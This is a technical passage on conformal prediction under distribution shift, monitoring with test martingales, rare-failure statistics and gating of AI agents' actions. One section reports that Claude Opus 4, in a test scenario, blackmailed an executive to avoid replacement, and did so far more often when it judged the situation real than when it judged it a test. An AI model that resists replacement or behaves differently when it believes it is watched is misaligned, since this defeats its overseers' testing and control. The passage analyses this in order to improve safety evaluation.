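Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, followed eight prediction tasks from a supply-chain dataset through the COVID-19 pandemic. In each task, a model predicts one property of an order, such as its payment terms or shipping point. Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020 and calibrated them on half of the records from February to July 2020, with a coverage target of 90%. Lee then tested them on the other half and on records from after July, repeating this with 50 random seeds for each task. Each calibration set had more than 35,000 cases, so unlucky sampling can't explain a large shortfall in coverage.

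| Task | Possible labels | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Drop in a 2019 comparison (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 2.0 |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 0.0 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 0.5 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 1.5 |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 1.8 |
| Delivery terms (items) | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 0.6 |
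| Delivery terms (orders) | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 1.2 |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

All eight tasks covered the same months, but three lost more than 70 points of coverage and one lost almost nothing. For comparison, Lee trained models on data from 2018, calibrated them on the first half of 2019 and tested them on the second half. No task lost more than 2 points in that test, so a team that had checked its guarantee in 2019 would have had no warning of the larger losses.

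The averages also hide wide variation between models that differed only in their random seed. For sales groups, half of the models had coverage of 0.5% or less. For shipping points, half had coverage of about 90% or more, but a minority of failures pulled the average down.

Lee ran three standard shift detectors on the same data. One measures a distance between the old and new records, one trains a classifier to tell them apart, and one, common in credit scoring, compares how often values fall into each range. All three flagged a shift on all eight tasks, but the strength of the signal was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage (rank correlation at most 0.19). The third detector's alarms mean little, because Lee set its cutoff at 0.002 instead of the conventional 0.1. The classifier scored above 99.9% on every task, perhaps because the records contain document numbers, nearly all of which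 are new in the later period. Detectors like these can show that exchangeability has failed, but a team still would not know from them whether to withdraw its model.

How heavily a model relied on its single most important input was a better guide to its loss of coverage. The rank correlation between the two was 0.83 across the eight tasks, and 0.85 when eight datasets from other fields were added. Two of the three worst models relied mainly on the document number. That reliance can't fully explain their loss of coverage, because document numbers were presumably just as new in the 2019 comparison, when coverage held. Lee's models are gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. When Lee repeated the analysis with neural networks, the correlation fell to 0.43, which could easily be chance.

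In the three worst tasks, the models became more confident as their coverage fell sharply, so a team watching for rising uncertainty would have been reassured. Adaptive conformal inference recovered 48 to 72 percentage points of coverage on these tasks, but for sales groups the prediction sets grew to include at least 74% of the 459 labels.

### New clinics and new mixtures

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to recognise tumours in tissue images from three clinics and calibrated them on 1,000 images. Coverage met its target on further images from those clinics but fell short on images from two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored coverage. Every new clinic would have to do the same, which Mehrtens and colleagues call a potentially very large burden.

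Resampling the original test images to change the proportions of tumour and healthy tissue also brought coverage below the target. This happens because coverage differs between labels. In a second experiment on seven skin conditions, coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other condition, including melanoma. A clinic that sees more melanoma would therefore have lower average coverage, even if its images of each condition looked the same as the old ones.

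Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, measured how much a change in the mixture of groups affects coverage. They sorted photographs into 26 groups, calibrated on an even mixture, and tested on 100 uneven ones. With a target of 90%, standard conformal prediction averaged 90% to 91% coverage, but the standard deviation across mixtures was 1.4 to 2.7 points, depending on the network and the score. A 10% error limit could therefore easily become a 12% error rate. Using a second network to estimate which groups the test images came from, and reweighting the calibration data to match, reduced the standard deviation to below one point. These losses are small compared with Lee's, partly because the calibration set included every group that appeared in the tests.

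### The same questions at a different temperature

Exchangeability depends on the whole process that produces a score, including settings unrelated to users. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained models the same and changed only the sampling temperature and the quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory. They tested eight language models with up to 7 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in which most questions have ten options.

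They deployed every model with its weights rounded to four bits and a temperature of 0.5, and aimed for 90% coverage. Calibrating at those settings gave an average coverage of 90.2%. Calibrating at the eleven other combinations of settings they tried gave 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

Changing the temperature can do this much damage because halving it squares every probability and then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a model assigns 60% to a wrong answer and 10% to the right one, and divides the rest equally among eight others. Halving the temperature reduces the right answer's probability to 2.6%. If the prediction set includes every answer above 5%, it contains the right answer at the old temperature but not at the new one.

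The effect varied widely between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target. A mismatch in settings is the easiest failure of exchangeability to rule out, because the developer chooses the settings and can compare them with those used in calibration. If the settings have to vary, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating at each combination and using the most conservative threshold, which keeps the guarantee for all of those combinations.

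Developers have less control over what people ask. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, calibrated language models on one MMLU-Pro subject and tested them on another. Averaged over five models, an existing method's prediction sets left out the right answer 14.4% of the time. A score based on how the model's internal layers respond to the question reduced this to 11.9% and also produced smaller sets. A better score can reduce the effect of a shift, but the paper does not claim that it restores the guarantee.

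### What unlabelled data can show

Prompts usually arrive well before anyone knows the right answers, so a check that needed only prompts would be useful, although it could not detect a change in which answers are right. The loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions, but Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, point out that nobody can estimate this distance without the right answers from deployment. They also consider it infeasible to estimate a density ratio directly from text, so their method first turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning, and trains a classifier to tell calibration embeddings from deployment ones. The resulting ratios can still be so uneven that the prediction set has to include every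 answer, so they limit the weight of the new prompt.

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use unlabelled data from deployment to bound the loss of coverage, averaged over all coverage targets. A classifier gives a score to every possible label, so the score of the true label must lie between the lowest and the highest. This limits how far the true scores can have moved. They acknowledge that the bound may be loose if nothing is known about the shift.

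Without labels, a team can be sure only that a prediction set containing every possible label includes the true one and that an empty set doesn't. A confident classifier mostly produces sets with a single label, so its coverage could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Lee's three worst models were in roughly this position, since they grew more confident as they failed.

A team could have settled the matter by getting the true labels for 20 randomly chosen orders, and it would have learned more about its guarantee than it could from all three detectors. At 90% coverage, the chance that 12 or fewer of the 20 prediction sets contain the true label is less than one in 2,000. At the 22% coverage of the shipping-condition task, the chance that more than 12 do is even smaller.

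### Betting against exchangeability

If labels keep arriving, a monitor can test exchangeability continuously. Conformal test martingales, which Vovk and two co-authors introduced in 2003, treat the test as a gambling game. For each new case, the monitor computes a p-value, which is the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new score, with ties broken at random. A low p-value means the network did unusually badly on that case. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so past values do not help predict the next one.

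An imaginary gambler starts with one pound and bets on each p-value before seeing it. In *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), a bet on low values multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average factor is 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 100 pounds is at most 1%. A monitor that sounds an alarm at 100 pounds can therefore run forever with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm.

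In the earlier example, the car's stopping-distance errors range up to 5 metres on dry roads and up to 10 in snow. Half of the errors in snow are larger than any on a dry road, so their p-values are close to zero. The p-values of the other half are evenly spread. A gambler who bets on low p-values multiplies the money by about 1.2 per snowy stop and reaches 100 pounds after about 26 stops. By then, a fixed threshold would have missed about 14 times.

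Betting on low values usually loses money while nothing is wrong. After 100 dry stops, the same gambler would typically have lost 99% of the money and need about 26 more snowy stops to win it back. Practical strategies therefore leave some money unbet and move the rest between bets on low and high values.

### Detection times in WATCH

An ordinary martingale responds to any change that affects the scores, even a harmless one. In a test on American medical spending, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people in a way that raised coverage above its 90% target, and the ordinary martingale still sounded an alarm.

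WATCH avoids many of these alarms by running two martingales. The first monitors only the inputs. When it detects a change, the second starts to reweight the calibration data by an estimated density ratio. The second then tests the narrower claim that the relation between input and label is unchanged and the estimated ratio is correct. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work. If only the second does, the relation between input and label has probably changed. On a set of small photographs, WATCH raised no alarm at a slight change in brightness that set off the ordinary martingale, but it did at a severe one.

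The table shows how many cases each method took to raise an alarm after a harmful change in how labels relate to inputs, averaged over 200 runs. The comparison method tracks the miss rate directly, and both methods have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

| Dataset | WATCH | Tracking the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

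WATCH was three to five times as fast. Ordinary martingales were about as fast, so WATCH's advantage over them is that it avoids needless alarms. Under a weaker limit, which required only that false alarms be at least 20,000 cases apart on average, WATCH took 102 to 156 cases and tracking the miss rate took 111 to 193.

These delays are measured in labelled cases. A system that handles thousands of cases an hour would process 190 within minutes, but the alarm could sound only after someone had found the right answer for each of them.

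### Why silence is weak evidence

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but not missed changes. The gambler profits only from the kinds of change the bets are designed to detect. Suppose half of the network's errors become tiny and half become enormous. The p-values are then close to 0 or 1, with an average of one half. The bets described above still multiply the money by 1 on average, so the chance of ever reaching 100 pounds is still at most 1%, even though the miss rate of a 90% prediction set has risen from 10% to 50%. More flexible bets would catch this change, but they usually take longer to catch simpler ones.

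Small changes in a low error rate also take a long time to detect. Suppose the chatbot monitor's miss rate doubles from 1% to 2% and nothing else about the scores changes. Even a gambler who knew the new rate in advance would typically need about 1,200 labelled harmful outputs to reach 100 pounds. The company needed only 299 to establish the 1% limit with 95% confidence, so detecting that the limit no longer holds takes about four times as much data as establishing it. If harmful outputs are rare, collecting that many could take years.

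If a test martingale has not grown large over a year, that is evidence only about that year. Lee's models would probably have passed such a test throughout 2019.

### Verifying realizability

Realizability is no easier to verify than exchangeability. Data can refute it, for example if every rule in the class makes mistakes on correctly labelled cases, but in general they cannot confirm it. Suppose one fair coin toss per possible message permanently fixes whether that message counts as fraud. A class that contains every possible rule then contains a perfect one. Now suppose instead that a fresh toss decides the label each time a message arrives, so every rule is wrong half the time. As long as no message appears twice, the two situations produce data with the same distribution, and no test can distinguish them. With 2^64 equally likely messages, a repeat becomes likely only after about five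 billion have arrived.

A small class is easier to check. If one of the email filter's 1,000 cut-offs makes no mistakes on 10,000 messages, its error rate is at most about 0.1%. But no finite sample can reduce that bound to zero, and under an arbitrary shift a misfit of 0.1% raises Rejectron's guaranteed error rate to 9%.

A company can, however, make exchangeability true by design. If it picks 1,000 of last week's 100,000 outputs at random and labels them, those 1,000 are exchangeable with the other 99,000, however unusual the week was. Realizability can't be guaranteed this way, because sampling doesn't change whether a hypothesis class contains the truth. But the exchangeability guarantee covers only last week's outputs, which have already had their effects. Extending it to next week requires assuming that next week will be similar.

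### Shifts that an agent causes

Some shifts come from the system itself, for example when an agent uses its results to choose its next actions. If the agent's designers know the probability of each choice it made, they can correct for the shift exactly.

Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 trips, choosing between the stairs and the lift by coin toss, and uses those trips to calibrate a prediction of how long a trip will take. The prediction sets miss on 4% of trips by the stairs and 16% of trips by the lift, or 10% overall. The robot then starts taking the route with the better record on 90% of trips. If that route is the lift, the miss rate rises to 14.8%.

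*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, the 2024 paper mentioned earlier, gives the correction. As with covariate shift, each trip's weight is the probability that it is the new one, given all 101 trips but not their order. This is the total probability of the orders in which that trip comes last, divided by the total probability of all possible orders. The probability of each trip's duration, given its route, is a factor in every order, so it cancels. Only the choice probabilities remain, and the robot's software supplies them.

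In this example, a trip's weight is proportional to 0.9 if its route has the better record in the other 100 trips, and to 0.1 if it does not. Trips by the lift therefore usually count nine times as much as trips by the stairs, and the threshold has to rise until the weighted misses fall to about 10%. The software has to recalculate which route has the better record for every trip, because leaving one out can change the result.

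The calculation grows quickly as the agent makes more choices. After 100 random trips and five chosen ones, there are about 12 billion ways to fill the last five places from the 105 trips. Prinster and colleagues call the general weights intractable for this reason, so practical methods need approximations or simplifying assumptions.

The cancellation also fails if actions have lasting effects. If a trip in the lift wears out the motor, the duration of a later trip depends on earlier ones, and the designers would also need to know the probability of each duration given those earlier trips. Choice probabilities also help little when people respond to the system. The designers of a fraud filter, for example, have no record of how likely criminals were to change their wording.

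Monitoring such an agent requires a further assumption. The theorem behind WATCH requires each new case to depend only on which cases came before, not on their order. Early versions of the paper omitted this condition. A review of the theory with Claude Opus 5 revealed the gap, and the corrected version includes a counterexample with three observations. An agent that updates a neural network after every case would usually violate the condition, because the final weights depend on the order of training. The experiments do not involve such agents, so the correction does not affect their results.

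### Models that recognise tests

Test results are not exchangeable with later behaviour if a model acts differently when it notices a test. Two documents Anthropic published in 2025 suggest how large this effect can be.

Anthropic's 2025 report on agentic misalignment describes an invented scenario in which Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was a test. The model's own conclusions determined the two groups, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. The 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports a more direct experiment, in which researchers suppressed some of the model's internal representations of being tested and some kinds of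 misaligned behaviour became more common.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of the cases it classifies as tests and in 2% of all other cases. It classifies 90% of tests correctly and mistakes 5% of real use for tests. Its failure rate is then 0.29% in testing and 1.9% in use. In 10,000 tests, the developer would expect 29 failures, which would give an exact binomial 95% upper confidence limit of 0.40%. The true rate in use is almost five times that limit. More tests of the same kind would only bring the limit closer to 0.29%.

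The model's ability to tell tests from real use in this example shows that the two were never exchangeable. It identifies 90% of test inputs as tests, but only 5% of real inputs, so the total variation distance between the two distributions must be at least 0.85. A difference this large may not harm an ordinary classifier, whose errors might be equally common on artificial and real inputs. It matters here because the model's behaviour depends on the feature that separates the two.

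In principle, the developer could give more weight to the tests that the model did not recognise. In the example, the 10,000 tests would then have an effective sample size of about 1,100. But the developer would have to know which tests the model had recognised, and the model's output does not always show this. The weighting is also valid only if unrecognised tests resemble real use in every other way that affects behaviour.

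Random audits of real use avoid the problem, provided the model cannot tell which outputs the developer will audit. A developer can use these audits to measure common failures while the system runs. For a failure that must not happen even once, the developer would have to rely on evidence from tests before deployment, which the model may recognise as tests.

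## Whether an average error rate can bound rare or severe harm

Suppose exchangeability holds and the chatbot monitor misses 1% of harmful outputs. That figure is an average over every kind of harmful output. If 5% of harmful outputs are in Welsh, the monitor could miss 20% of those and none of the others, because 20% of 5% is 1%. Its coverage would be 99% overall but 80% in Welsh.

A group that makes up a share g of the cases can have a miss rate as high as α/g. If α is 1%, the monitor could miss every output in a group that makes up 1% of harmful outputs. If that group consists of instructions for building weapons, the average miss rate puts almost no bound on the worst harm.

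### Why coverage cannot hold for every input

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Predictions with 95% marginal coverage could be wrong for every patient under 25, if there are few such patients and the predictions for older patients are right often enough. Each patient would prefer conditional coverage, a 95% chance that the prediction is right for someone exactly like them.

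Vladimir Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no informative method can guarantee coverage of at least 1−α at each individual input for every distribution. The argument concerns inputs that are unlikely ever to recur exactly, such as a particular photograph x. Suppose the distribution is changed only in a tiny neighbourhood of x, so that photographs there have some other label y. If the neighbourhood has a probability of one in a billion, a calibration set of 10,000 cases will almost certainly contain nothing from it, so the data will look the same as before. Under the changed distribution, the prediction set for x must include y with probability at least 1−α. Because the data are almost certain to look the same under both distributions, the set must include y almost as often under the original one.

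The same reasoning applies to every other label. With K possible labels, the prediction set for x must contain at least (1−α)K of them on average, and if the labels can be any real number, its expected length is infinite. A monitor required to catch 99% of harm at each exact output would have to block every unfamiliar output with 99% probability, because any of them could be harmful under some distribution. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by showing that coverage at each input is equivalent to marginal coverage over a larger family of distributions.

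The proof relies on labels that can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. If developers assume that similar inputs have similar labels, they can approach coverage at each input as they collect more data, but the guarantee is then no longer distribution-free.

### What guarantees for groups cost

A more modest goal is to keep the miss rate at or below α in every group that makes up at least a share g of the cases. An overall miss rate of at most αg is enough, because a group that large with a miss rate above α would push the overall rate above αg. To miss at most 1% in every group that makes up 5% or more of harmful outputs, the monitor would need an overall miss rate of at most 0.05%. That takes at least 1,999 harmful examples, compared with 99 for an overall miss rate of 1%.

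Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than this if the guarantee must hold for every possible group of that size. For the doctor, guaranteeing 95% coverage in every group of at least 10% of patients requires 99.5% coverage overall. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, the intervals become 43% wider than they would be with 95% coverage overall. They widen even more when extreme errors are more common.

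Developers can do better by choosing the groups in advance. If the groups do not overlap, developers can calibrate a separate threshold for each, using only that group's cases. The usual guarantee then applies within each group, but each group needs a full-sized sample of its own. For a 1% limit with 95% confidence, the company needs 299 harmful examples in Welsh, 299 in English and so on. To be 95% confident that the claims for 20 languages are all correct, it needs 597 in each, or about 12,000 altogether. If it collects examples at random and one language accounts for 1% of them, it will need about 60,000 to get enough in that language.

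The company can use the language of an output to choose a threshold, but it does not know beforehand what kind of harm the output might do. It could calibrate one threshold for fraud and another for weapons, then apply the stricter one to every output. Barber and colleagues use a similar rule, giving an input that belongs to several groups the widest interval that any of those groups requires. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) argues that this can be infeasible to compute and far too conservative, and instead uses quantile regression to fit a threshold that varies with group membership.

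Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, extend that approach to overlapping groups defined by labels as well as inputs. Their bound on the gap between a group's coverage and the target is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data. For a group that makes up 5% of cases, with a 1% error target and 95% confidence, one term of this bound stays above one percentage point until the calibration set has about 34 million cases. In practice the method needs far less data. In a test on detecting toxic comments in 16 overlapping groups, its coverage was closer to the target on average than the alternatives' with more than about 500 calibration cases per group. With 250 per group, calibrating separately for toxic and non-toxic comments worked better.

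A safety team might want coverage among all inputs similar to a given one, without listing the groups. Barber and colleagues study this for balls, which contain all inputs within some distance of a centre. If each input is a list of 500 numbers and coverage must hold for all exchangeable data, their theorems rule out any real improvement over the crude method with 249 calibration cases or fewer. They guarantee nearly optimal intervals only with about two million cases, ignoring constants, for groups that make up at least 5% of the data. A safety team will usually have to name its groups, and only the weak average guarantee applies to a group that nobody thought of.

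### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a guarantee for the right group may allow too many failures. In the clean-record test described earlier, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. The table shows how many failure-free trials various limits require and how many failures each limit still allows.

| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
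|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 1 |

A thousand errors in a billion conversations would be a good record if the errors were rude replies, but a catastrophe if they were usable sets of instructions for a biological weapon. An average error rate is enough only in a low-stakes setting, like the one that the debate safety case requires.

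For the most severe failures, developers want to know the chance that any will occur. They can use the ranking argument behind conformal prediction to address this. Suppose a company plans a billion uses and has already observed 19 billion without a failure. If the 20 blocks of a billion uses are exchangeable, the chance that only the last block contains a failure is at most 1 in 20. To limit this risk to 5% without further assumptions, the company therefore needs 19 times as much failure-free testing as planned use.

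### A billion hours without a failure

Engineers faced this problem long before neural networks. Rules for civil aircraft limited catastrophic failures to one per billion hours of operation, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that software was that reliable. Even this limit allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

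They assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and describe an observer's belief about the rate by a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a.

For an observer with no prior knowledge, this becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of surviving another billion. To have a 95% chance of surviving another t hours, it must have run for 19t hours, the same factor of 19 as in the ranking argument.

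A strong prior belief shortens the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. If a is 1, the median time to failure is b + t₀, so 1,000 hours of testing raise it by only 1,000 hours. An observer who wants a median of a million hours after that test has to start with a median of 999,000 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini considered where such confidence might come from. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, an observer with no prior opinion would give it a probability of (n+1)/(n+2) of succeeding next time. That is 95% after 18 successes, assuming the new project resembles the old ones. Formal proofs apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

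In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by this conclusion but denied having set any fixed numerical limit. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. The weak points are then the realism of the simulation and the correctness of the program that marks each run as a pass or a failure.

### How prior evidence shortens the test

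Later researchers tried to make better use of partial prior knowledge. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

Suppose assessors want to claim that a failure rate is at most one in a million, and earlier evidence makes them 90% confident that it is at most one in ten million. The worst prior consistent with that evidence puts 90% of its weight on exactly one in ten million and the other 10% just above one in a million. Every million failure-free trials multiplies the odds of the claim by about 2.5, so the assessors reach 95% confidence after about 830,000 trials, compared with three million without prior evidence. But if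 the earlier evidence had made them 90% confident only that the rate was at most one in a million, the worst prior would put all its weight at or just above that limit, and failure-free trials would add almost nothing to their confidence.

The saving therefore depends on high confidence in a target much stricter than the claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) concludes that the method removes a source of dangerous optimism but that some reliability targets will remain too high to verify. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the tests must all use the same version of the software. An AI company that updates its model every month would have to restart the count each time or justify carrying over some of the old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) offers a way to carry over evidence when a vehicle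 moves to a new environment, by giving earlier operation less weight.

Another option is to argue that the software has no faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose testing a theory that uses confidence in fault-freeness to predict failure-free operation. If assessors are 90% confident that a program has no faults, and it has completed a million tasks without failing, the chance that it will complete another million is at least 97%, whatever its failure rate would be if it did have faults. Over any longer period, the chance is at least 90%. With no prior knowledge, the chance that it will complete another million tasks is 50%.

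Developers could use such predictions to expand a deployment in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes such a policy, called confidence bootstrapping, in which early stages limit exposure and each clean stage supports a stronger prediction for the next. In the example, each stage could be as long as all the earlier ones combined and still have a 97% chance of success. Without the 90% confidence, a stage with a 95% chance of success could be only a nineteenth as long as all the earlier ones combined.

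Few people would give a large neural network a 90% chance of having no faults. That claim is more plausible for a simple component around it, such as a few lines of code that stop an agent from paying anyone more than a fixed amount. Evidence for such a claim comes from knowing how the system works, which a distribution-free guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A risk budget for a whole task

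An AI agent may take a hundred actions in one task, and one bad action can ruin the task. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of violations. If the agent attempted a violation with each of the hundred actions and the misses were independent, at least one violation would get through in 63% of tasks.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a guarantee for whole tasks. A gate scores each action an agent proposes and allows or blocks it before it takes effect. Let H be the number of steps in the task and δ the acceptable chance that any violation gets through. The developer uses conformal risk control to calibrate the gate on labelled violations, so that it misses a violation with probability at most δ/H. The chance that any violation gets through is at most the sum of the chances of a miss at each of the H steps, so it is at most δ.

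This proof assumes that the labels are correct and that violations in the calibration set are exchangeable with those the agent will propose in use. The steps need not be independent. Like other conformal guarantees, the resulting guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

Splitting a 1% budget evenly over 100 steps lets the gate miss 0.01% of violations. The developer then needs at least 9,999 labelled violations, because with fewer the only valid rule is to block everything. To be 95% confident that the particular gate it deploys meets this limit, the developer would need about 30,000.

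Ray tested 23 language-model judges on 132 instructions, 35 of which were violations, using half for calibration and treating each instruction as a single step. With a 5% limit on misses, every judge had to block everything because there were too few violations for calibration. The limit requires at least 19, and half of 35 is 17 or 18, so better judges would not have helped. With a 10% limit, one judge missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

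The factor of H allows for an agent that attempts a violation at every step. One way to reduce the requirement is to show that agents attempt at most one violation per task on average. A miss rate of 1% would then be enough for the same 1% budget, and the minimum would return to 99 examples. That claim is hard to defend for an agent that might be deliberately trying to cause harm.

Ray also proves a guarantee for the other method, which calibrates on whole tasks and counts a task as a failure if any violation gets through. This removes the factor of H, so 99 tasks are enough for a 1% limit. But whole tasks have to be exchangeable, and blocking an action can change what the agent does next. The guarantee also averages over all tasks, including those without violations, so if only one task in 200 contains a violation, a gate that allows everything already meets the 1% limit. A developer who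 wants to catch 99% of the tasks that contain violations needs 99 examples of such tasks.

### Releasing only some of the answers

A system that can decline to answer needs a guarantee about the answers it releases. Suppose a hospital's assistant releases answers to 10% of all questions and releases wrong answers to 1% of all questions. Then 10% of the released answers are wrong.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) limits the error rate among released answers at every moment, even while developers continue to train the model. A program called the verifier marks each answer as a pass or a failure. The method considers 15 thresholds on the model's uncertainty and, for each, runs a betting game like the one used to test exchangeability. An imaginary gambler bets that answers with uncertainty below the threshold fail less often than the allowed error rate, gaining a little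 money on each pass and losing much more on each failure. Once the gambler has made enough money, the method certifies that threshold. It then releases answers with uncertainty below the highest certified threshold, or none if it has not certified any.

By the theorem, with probability at least 1−2δ, the failure rate among released answers never exceeds the budget by more than a margin. This margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers released, and includes an allowance for drift. After 1,000 released answers with δ at 5%, its main term is about 7 percentage points if the unspecified constant in the formula is 1. That is more than the 5% budget in the hospital example. The proof also assumes that answers with higher uncertainty scores fail more often, and that the safe thresholds change only slowly between restarts of the game.

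Khosravi and Huo simulated 480 streams of questions from eight tests in medicine, finance, law, science and mathematics. None exceeded its budget, which is a better result than the theorem guarantees. In their main comparison, with budgets from 5% to 25%, the method released between 29% and 72% of answers. Adaptive conformal inference exceeded the same budgets in every stream, though it is designed to meet them only in the long run. In five further tests, the model kept training between rounds, and none of the 100 streams exceeded its budget.

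They also rearranged the questions in 16 ways designed to mislead the method. Again no stream exceeded its limit on released errors, but in 9 of the 16 settings the method released no answers, which guarantees that it meets the limit. This contradicts their summary, which describes the method as giving answers in every setting.

The method is useful only if the verifier's result arrives after the answer has gone out. If the hospital had the result beforehand, it could withhold every answer that failed.

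### What the label measures

The hospital's verifier checks doses, drug conflicts and citations against fixed rules, but an answer that passes every check can still harm a patient. Khosravi and Huo say that their guarantee covers only what the verifier measures, and they leave verifiers that make mistakes as an open problem. If a language model labels outputs as harmful or not, a conformal or binomial guarantee likewise limits only how often the monitor disagrees with that model's labels.

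Suppose the judge recognises 90% of harmful outputs, and the company calibrates its monitor to miss 1% of those. The monitor could miss anywhere from 0% to 100% of the other 10%, so its miss rate on all harmful outputs lies between 0.9% and 10.9%. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's suspicion scores, the recognised outputs are a fair sample of all harmful ones and the overall miss rate is still 1%. The mistakes are unlikely to be unrelated if the judge and the monitor are similar language models, because the same disguise may fool both.

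The judge does less damage when it mistakenly labels harmless outputs as harmful. If 5% of the outputs it labelled harmful are really harmless, the monitor misses at most 1%/0.95, or about 1.05%, of the rest. The harmless ones probably have low suspicion scores, so they also lower the threshold and make the monitor stricter.

A company that knows how often the judge errs can correct a measured rate. Let s be the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, f the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake, and o the share of all outputs that it flags. The true rate of harm is

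(o − f)/(s − f).

If the judge flags 0.3% of outputs, with s at 90% and f at 0.1%, the true rate is about 0.22%. If f is instead 0.2%, the true rate is about 0.11%. The correction assumes that s and f are the same in deployment as when the company measured them, and that the company measured them against correct labels. The correction is of little use for very rare harms. To estimate a rate of one in a million, the company would have to know f to within less than one in a million, which would take millions of correctly labelled harmless outputs.

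Random audits require weaker assumptions. In prediction-powered inference, the judge labels every output and people check a random sample. The estimated rate of harm is the judge's overall rate plus the sample average of the human label minus the judge's label. The estimate is valid whatever errors the judge makes, provided that the sample is random and the human labels are right. Suppose the judge labels a million outputs, people check 10,000, the true rate of harm is 2%, and people and the judge disagree on 1% of cases. The standard error is then about 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for the human labels alone. Adding the judge therefore reduces the standard error almost as much as doubling the number of outputs people check.

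The judge cannot replace audits when the harm is rare. Showing that at most one in a million of the outputs the judge passed is harmful would still take three million audits that find no harm, unless the company assumes something about where the judge is likely to make mistakes.

Human reviewers make mistakes too, and adding more of them helps only if they make different ones. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful outputs would both miss only 1% if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini described a similar hope for software in 1993. Engineers had separate teams write versions of the same program so that one version could catch another's faults. Experiments found that this improved reliability much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs were difficult for every version. Similarly, if 10% of harmful outputs are too subtle for any reviewer to recognise,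 adding reviewers can't reduce the share missed below 10%.
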